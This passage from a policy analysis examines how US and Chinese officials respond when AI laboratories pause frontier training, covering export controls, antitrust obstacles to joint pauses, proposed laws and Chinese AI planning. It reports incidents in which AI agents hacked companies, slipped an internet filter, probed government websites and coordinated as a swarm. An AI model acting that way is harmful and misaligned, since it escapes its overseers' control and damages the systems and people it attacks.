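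The law is also more useful for restricting a release than for slowing training. Export controls apply when technology reaches a foreigner, and an American team training a model in an American data centre is not sending it to anyone abroad. BIS could slow a laboratory by requiring licences for its foreign researchers to work with model weights. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control would make it very difficult to recruit the foreign talent on which American AI depends, which would damage the lead that officials wanted to protect.

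A president who worries about China can accept a temporary ban on a model more easily than a pause in training, because a withdrawn model can return within a day, while lost months of training are hard to recover. Critics still warned that this ban would help foreign competitors, and a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in American AI companies.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a broader shift among policymakers from asking whether a model should exist to asking who may use it. That approach works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because BIS could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

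Controls on release also do not prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. In July, an OpenAI agent still in testing hacked a technology start-up. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An export ban would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not yet given the model to customers.

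## How did Washington react when laboratories slowed themselves in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training in 2026 without a government order. Their decisions are the most direct evidence of how Washington treats a laboratory that chooses to slow down. Trump and his officials attacked the idea of slowing the whole industry, but several of them told any individual company that feared its own models to stop building them.

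### What the laboratories held back

The first pauses came after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face during a test in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it had taken a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also suspended use of its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning.

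OpenAI went further in September. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

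| Announced or reported | Laboratory | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards |
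| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

OpenAI's pauses were hard to criticise because they followed embarrassing failures. Urging OpenAI to keep training after its agents had probed government websites would have meant asking it to ignore a security problem. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether Washington would accept a slowdown, because Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it.

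### What Amodei asked for in September

Officials reacted much more to Amodei's request that everyone slow down than to the pauses themselves. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for the request. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. He was also alarmed by how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

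Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about how a capable AI system goes wrong. He wrote that today's models can teach them a great deal, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

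1. Each frontier laboratory would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of its staff. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
3. The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while keeping export controls on chips.

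An extra year is longer than the American lead, which most estimates put at four to nine months. If American laboratories reached a dangerous level of capability a year later than planned and Chinese laboratories kept to schedule, the Chinese laboratories would get there first. Amodei's larger aim therefore depends on the third step, or on chip controls that lengthen the lead. Officials who worry about China have a good argument against that aim, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks.

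Amodei also signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that describes laboratories as trapped by competition. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted more than 1,100 signatories from frontier laboratories, including chief scientists and co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Critics called them naive about China and said they were asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

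Amodei's main competitors largely agreed with him. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Even before the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry body to set safety standards. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* cites the Washington Post's view that such a body could be a first step towards an agreement on pace.

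### Trump's answer

Trump rejected a slowdown within a day. He said at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

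*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a call Trump made the same day to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told him that robots would not take over the world. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if strictly applied.

Trump's arguments do not fit together well. If the danger is a hoax, the country does not need a strong president to guard against it. Yet he also claimed credit, without explaining what he meant, for already stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His Commerce Department had suspended two of the company's models in June. He was therefore defending a president's freedom to restrain a laboratory case by case, while objecting to general rules that would bind him as well as the companies.

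Trump also had economic reasons to object. Stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September because investors thought a slower build-out of AI would reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials. Garekar writes that Trump sees AI as supercharging the American economy. An official who cares about investment might resist a slowdown even if China matched it.

### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

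Vice President Vance was less dismissive than Trump but suspicious of the companies. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reported that on 14 September he questioned why leading AI companies were asking the government to regulate them. He also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, which left more room for legislation than Trump's posts did.

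On the All-In podcast, Vance accepted that Amodei sincerely believed what he wrote and was not trying to write rules that favoured his own company. But Vance criticised developers who called for global regulation of a danger they were creating. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He added that companies desperate to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not access the tools they needed.

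The last complaint concerns release rather than training. It conflicts with the first, because a laboratory that stopped building a powerful model would have no defensive tools to share. It is also hard to reconcile with the June suspension, when the government itself cut customers off from Anthropic's newest models.

David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. But he wrote on 13 September that he supported any company slowing down because it found its unreleased models frightening. He told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks added that their motive for slowing down was not purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge lawsuits.

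Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said much the same on Fox News a week later. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), he argued that a company convinced its technology was unsafe could stop without being forced. He also said the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before.

### The Pentagon's two answers

The two Pentagon officials who spoke that month took different positions. On 16 September, Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic over military use, opposed new rules for AI companies. He preferred to let them develop products and hold them responsible under existing law when something went wrong. Asked about the Hugging Face attack, he said he did not know what kind of regulation would have stopped it. But he suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while studying the risks, according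 to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital officer for AI, was firmer. On 23 September, hours before Chinese president Xi Jinping arrived in the United States, he called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, MeriTalk reported. He said the Pentagon wanted to use the industry's commercial dominance for military purposes. Up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, its AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who had previously used AI across the department.

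The comparison with disarmament is weak when a laboratory postpones a new model, because the 2 million users would keep the models they already rely on. It works better for a long slowdown of the whole industry, because the military would have to wait for better systems while China continued to improve its own.

| Speaker | Date in September | On slowing the industry | On one company slowing itself |
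|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 13–14 | Rejected it | Did not address it |
| Sacks (no longer in office) | 13 | Saw an attempt at regulatory capture | Supported the company's right to decide |
| Vance | 14, and a podcast | Suspicious, but open to agreed rules | Told companies to stop if their work was dangerous |
| Michael | 16 | Opposed new rules | Suggested voluntary pauses |
| Kratsios | 20 | Saw no need for compulsion | Told worried companies to stop |
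| Stanley | 23 | Called it unilateral disarmament | Did not address it |

### Did anyone penalise a slower laboratory?

None of these statements contains an order to train faster or a threat to punish a company for slowing down. The closest to a threat is Trump's boast that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He was arguing that no new laws were necessary, so reading it as a warning against caution would be a stretch.

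The government's actions against laboratories in 2026 also concerned other decisions. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it thought their release was dangerous. Officials were not trying to make the company train sooner in either case.

Officials could have pressed a laboratory privately. A phone call asking a company to start a training run on time would leave little evidence. If the company agreed, outsiders would see only a laboratory keeping to its schedule.

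The pauses were also easy for the government to tolerate. They were short, they left older models available, and other American companies kept working. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* still observed that nobody seemed willing to slow the AI race. Washington's tolerance of these pauses is weak evidence that it would tolerate a long one, or one that included every leading laboratory.

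### What happens without antitrust cover

Sacks was right that a company needs no permission to slow down alone. But Amodei wanted his competitors to slow down too, and he may well need permission for that. He asked the government for a "limited" antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate. The replies that reporters quoted in September did not address his request.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the legal danger of a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons behind them. An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause in building new models looks very much like one.

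Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. Engineers once tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers.

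The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a laboratory would stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other laboratories would then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
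| Each laboratory signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Laboratories sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| Congress requires every laboratory to stop at certain thresholds | Largely removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

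Companies would want firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on one another and consequences for cheating. These terms would make a pause work better, but they would also give a prosecutor written proof that an agreement existed.

Without legal cover, a laboratory that stops alone for 90 days can lose a three-month lead over an American competitor that continues, so its managers are likely to choose a shorter pause or one that leaves most research running.

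Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers could still bring class actions, and state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal policy, could still sue. Courts triple the damages in successful private antitrust cases, so if customers persuaded a court that a pause had cost them $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. With a 20% chance of losing such a case, the expected damages would be $600 million, plus years of legal fees.

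The government has a legitimate reason to be careful with antitrust exemptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were together worth nearly $6 trillion in September, and an agreement to hold back new models could also protect their prices and shut out smaller companies. Felstead, who wants to make safety cooperation easier, opposes a general exemption and favors a narrow, conditional one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could at least clarify which pauses a court would judge case by case.

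Telling companies to stop by themselves is therefore less neutral than it sounds, especially since a president could sponsor a joint pause under the Defense Production Act.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It leaves the companies to decide how fast they work.

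The Accord could still slow a laboratory indirectly. For example, if an auditor found that a company could not detect when its agents left their test environment, the board committee could postpone the next training run. If an official wanted the run to go ahead, the chief executive could defend the delay by pointing to a document that the president had signed.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the Accord for advocating measures similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An auditor under the Accord would probably meet the same resistance, and without legal powers could do little about it.

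On 19 September Trump also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, and promised in the same remarks to do nothing that would stifle progress. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. This appears to be the same body under a new name.

Laboratories postpone training runs to prevent problems, while an emergency force responds after one has occurred. The force could still affect the pace of research if it investigated an incident and concluded that companies had moved too fast. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief makes the group more likely to treat AI mainly as a security problem, which could support both caution about escaped agents and speed in competing with China.

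Another change suggests that the White House wants closer control over the government's own experts. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office after a recent request, which raised concerns about their independence. Their independence matters for any law on the pace of AI research, because Amodei has suggested CAISSI as the kind of agency that could set the limits.

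### Anthropic's delay in November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was postponing its next pre-training run, in the same essay that proposed a federal law. The company wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend.

Postponing the training run is only part of Anthropic's slowdown. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. If these staff do not return, their absence could slow new models for much longer than six weeks, but smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the delay.

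Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use that model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law with an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

A waiting period delays research by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up research by a fraction g, a wait of W days loses about g × W days of work at the old pace.

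| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 3 days lost | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 100% | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The limit therefore slows progress only a little while each new model helps moderately with building the next, and much more as AI gets better at building AI. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. An official worried about China would object for the same reason, since the limit would hold American laboratories back most when a lead was growing fastest.

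The exception for safety work could also weaken the rule. A researcher who uses the new model to train its successor to follow instructions more reliably could call this alignment work, but it would also make the successor more useful. An agency would need people inside the laboratory to distinguish safety work from capabilities work, which is one reason Amodei's proposal includes embedded evaluators.

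### Two proposals for limiting pace

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
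3. Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier laboratory.
4. A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Regulators could stop the training or use of models that passed a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

The fifth part would let a careful laboratory continue, while a cap on computing power would hold back every company alike. Amodei prefers the fifth part's approach for laws on pace but, as Diario TI notes, does not propose thresholds, which leaves the hardest decisions to the agency. If the White House could steer the agency, a president who regarded the risk as a hoax might set thresholds too high for any model to reach. He might also apply them strictly to one company that had annoyed him.

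Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours after Amodei's. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show it could control the risks of that level. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

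OpenAI wants to measure a model's ability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would score 4, and one that gave it one in two would score 2, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. A regulator could compare the scores only if every laboratory used the same text and divided it into pieces in the same way.

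The larger difference is enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to act because he does not think voluntary measures can bind every company. OpenAI asks the industry to agree on common rules, but UA.News found no explanation of the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke them. The OpenAI plan would therefore raise the antitrust problem directly, while a statute like the one Amodei wants would mostly avoid it.

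Critics saw self-interest in both. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, argued that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let the biggest laboratories write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress had leaked, and one of the company's top lobbyists promised revisions addressing whether federal rules would override state laws. In his essay, Amodei now says that states should generally be free to go further.

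The charge of regulatory capture does not explain the delay, because the delay set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. The country would lose much less, since other American companies are close behind. Freedom Bunker reported that Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

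### Washington's response to the delay

Early coverage of Anthropic's announcement shows no official response to the delay itself. Reporters recorded what investors, founders and bloggers thought. Mynavi News reported that shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, but they fell because Amodei had written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

Officials' silence for a few days did not mean they approved of the delay, because they had several other reasons to say nothing. Other American companies were still training, the existing Claude models still worked, and Anthropic had done what Sacks and Kratsios had told worried companies to do. Officials who criticised the delay would have had to explain why that advice no longer applied.

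January will be a better test of Washington's reaction. Amodei has warned that Anthropic will postpone the run again if its security and alignment have not improved enough. A second delay would widen the gap with American competitors and perhaps shrink the lead over China. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise. If it did so after a private conversation with officials, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had been pressured or had changed its mind.

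### Bills in Congress

Congress could order laboratories to slow down together, which would solve most of the antitrust problem, but as of September it showed little sign of doing so. Garekar described lawmakers as divided and without firm plans, although they were discussing limits on catastrophic risks and a ban on superintelligence. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, criticised the idea of Congress acting.

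Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching proposal on 23 September, a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place. He also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and prohibit superintelligence. Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, and his own plan would let training continue but stop individual models that failed a test.

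A pause imposed by American law alone would face the objection about China. Sanders proposes an agreement with Beijing, while Amodei wants to slow China down through stricter export controls on chips and limits on its remote use of data centres abroad. thezvi supports three bills for this purpose, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Amodei wants laboratories to use the longer lead from chip controls to proceed more cautiously, but the administration already supports the controls as a way to win the race. Officials could therefore adopt the controls and keep the extra lead instead of using it for caution.

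### The November elections and public opinion

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill and could push one through. Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

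The new majority's committees can summon officials and executives without Trump's approval, and demand documents about contracts and private letters. They could ask under oath whether anyone had pressed a laboratory to keep to its training schedule. The answers would fill the largest gap in the evidence about how Washington treated these pauses. The committees could also write conditions into spending bills that Trump needs to sign to keep the government open.

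Public opinion is shifting in a way that could help the laboratories, but there is little evidence of what people think about the pace of AI research. In a Pew Research Center survey published in August, more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Job losses were one of their main worries. The Associated Press reported before the election that many voters also opposed new data centres and feared that AI would harm education.

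None of these worries is about how much of AI research should be directed by people. Congress could respond to them with laws on jobs, schools or data centres and leave training schedules alone. Limits on data centres would still slow frontier research by reducing the supply of computing power, but they would also slow every laboratory's safety work and would not give people any more control over the research that continued.

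## Does Beijing push Chinese laboratories, and would it let one slow down?

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually assume that Chinese laboratories would keep going. That depends partly on the Chinese government, which pushes its AI companies mainly to spread AI through the economy and to use Chinese chips. Its published plans contain very little about superintelligence, and it has held companies back when it cared more about self-reliance or political control. No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced that it was delaying a model for safety, so there is no direct test of how Beijing would react.

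### What the official plans aim for

The most detailed guide to Chinese AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released in August 2025. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials want the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Officials could reach those targets with models that already exist. A factory that uses an agent to schedule repairs counts towards the 90% whether its model is the best in the world or a year old. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train its next model six months late with little effect on the targets, as long as it kept selling its current model to factories.

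The AI Plus plan also supports research on models. The State Council called for more efficient training methods, several competing technical approaches and very large computing clusters. All of these would help a laboratory that wanted to build superintelligence, but the plan does not set that goal.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, comes closer. In one clause, officials promise to explore "development paths" for a technology whose Chinese name translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), calls this the first appearance of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023. It considers the wording deliberately cautious, with no date or preferred method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th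 Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to general abilities.

The government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, Johanna Costigan concludes that Beijing sees AGI as worth exploring over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

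China's other two main documents are about rules. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. It is a diplomatic programme that asks countries to share technology, help poorer states build computing capacity and develop common safety standards, with the United Nations at the centre. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated in September 2025, is voluntary guidance for companies. It discusses the danger that future systems could escape human control, for example by copying themselves or acquiring resources. The five-year plan is vaguer about risk, and its only concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

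| Document | Main aim | Superintelligence or AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | International cooperation and wide access to AI | Not a goal |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Use of AI across the economy | Not a goal |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Managing risks | A source of danger if humans lose control |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Use of AI across the economy, and self-reliance in chips | One cautious clause on exploring AGI |

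### Money, computing power and chips

The Chinese state rarely needs to give laboratories orders, because it can make its preferred choice the cheapest one. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, gives an example from government purchasing, where the Finance Ministry has proposed judging bids for domestic products as if they cost 20% less. Under that rule, an agency would treat a Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan as costing 96,000 and choose it over a foreign one priced at 100,000. A Chinese supplier could charge up to 25% more than a foreign competitor and still match its bid.

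Sun adds that energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Companies have responded to these incentives. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it.

The state also influences who gets computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes plans for a national network that would send work to underused data centres. She thinks Beijing is focusing on using its chips efficiently because it can do little more to speed up the engineers trying to make better ones. The state can provide money more easily. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reported that some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%.

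These incentives reward laboratories for using Chinese chips and supplying Chinese industry, but not for reaching a given level of ability by a given date. The five-year plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods in state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy of Georgetown University. A laboratory that wanted to spend longer on safety could cite that promise, although officials meant the promise to help companies innovate.

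### Travel and registration

Beijing also treats AI researchers as a national asset. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. Such limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to meet their American counterparts, and any agreement on pace would require such meetings.

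Registration gives the state a more formal hold over companies. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The assessment mostly covers content, including political content. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could use an unregistered model to automate its research for months without going through the state's main approval process.

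China's controls are strongest over releases, which were also the target of the American export-control directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. But China routinely reviews products before release, while Washington relies on voluntary tests and emergency letters.

### When Beijing has slowed companies down

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems kept DeepSeek from completing a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's for training. The problems contributed to a delay in the model's release.

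The account rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, officials slowed DeepSeek, one of China's strongest laboratories, because they wanted it to depend less on American technology. They probably didn't intend the delay, but a government that put speed above everything else would have let DeepSeek use whichever chips worked best.

China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are a clearer example of intentional restraint. These services simulate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom humanlike agents before the deadline. Both companies gave up a product because the government required it, though they remained free to train more capable models.

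Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calls part of the Chinese approach "trigger-based regulation". Officials let companies experiment, then intervene quickly when a problem becomes visible. She warns that this can produce sharp swings, as it did during an earlier crackdown on technology companies. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped and attacked other companies, as OpenAI's did in July, officials might therefore halt its work much more abruptly than OpenAI voluntarily paused its own.

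### How far Chinese laboratories have automated research

Very little public evidence shows how much of their own research DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI have automated. None of them appears to have published anything like Anthropic's index, and outsiders have made no assessment comparable to METR's. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so anyone can test what the models can do. But the weights do not show how a company made its model or how closely people supervised the work.

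The gap between Chinese and American models, which most estimates put at four to nine months, is weak evidence of whether Beijing pushes its laboratories. A laboratory could be six months behind because its researchers do more of the work themselves, because it has fewer chips, or because it waits to copy American advances.

The shortage of chips probably limits automation at Chinese laboratories more than policy does. If a Chinese laboratory had a seventh of Anthropic's computing power, roughly the ratio between the two countries' total capacity, it could run about 4,300 agents of the same kind at once, compared with Anthropic's 30,000. Models that need less computing power would raise that number, but agents also need chips to run the experiments they design.

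China's chip shortage means that keeping people in charge of research may slow a Chinese laboratory less than an American one, at least while the shortage lasts. Suppose that a laboratory's staff can review 60 experiments a day. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips for 50 could have people review every one without slowing down. An American laboratory with enough chips for 350 would have to leave 290 of them unreviewed or not run them. The shortage also weakens the fear that China will gain a decisive advantage by removing human reviewers, because its laboratories would run out of chips before they ran out of reviewers.

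### The case that China is racing to superintelligence

Some Americans, including the commissioner Jacob Helberg and James Pethokoukis, think China is already in the race. Pethokoukis cited Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said publicly that he wants to build AGI.

The five-year plan gave this side new material. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the plan's clause on AGI as an official goal, but adds that officials who gave AGI half a sentence probably do not understand its importance. One reader replied that similar wording had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017 and meant only AI with many uses. Another answered that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans carry more weight with officials.

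Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes that officials wrote in the plan of winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition and repeatedly called for faster AI development. He finds striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both governments see AI as central to their rivalry and both support open models despite the risks. The main difference he sees is that China gives the state a much larger role. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems.

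### The case that China is running a different race

Most of the China specialists who studied the five-year plan see a government that cares more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and putting wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. AI Safety in China reaches a similar view and notes that much of the plan repeats AI Plus almost word for word. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects Beijing to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces. She calls its embrace of AI "all-in", so Beijing may still be pushing hard, but toward different goals.

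An opinion article in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, goes further, arguing that American executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular build-up of AI. They may well benefit from citing that threat, but their motives are not evidence about what China is doing.

China's chip purchases are better evidence. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with an American licence, because China was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent also thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would want every H200 it could get, whereas one that expected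 a contest lasting decades might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off its supply. The second fits China's behaviour better, and also fits the reported pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

This evidence has limits. Bessent has an interest in presenting American export controls as successful. The AI Plus plan and the five-year plan predate the summer of 2026, when AI progress sped up and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so Chinese leaders may have changed their minds. The same computing clusters can serve factories or train a frontier model, so Beijing could switch aims faster than it could build the clusters.

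The Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence, although several Chinese companies would like to build it. This is only partly reassuring for American officials, because Chinese laboratories trailing by a few months would still overtake American ones that stopped for long enough, whatever Beijing's main goal.

### Beijing's reply to the American calls to slow

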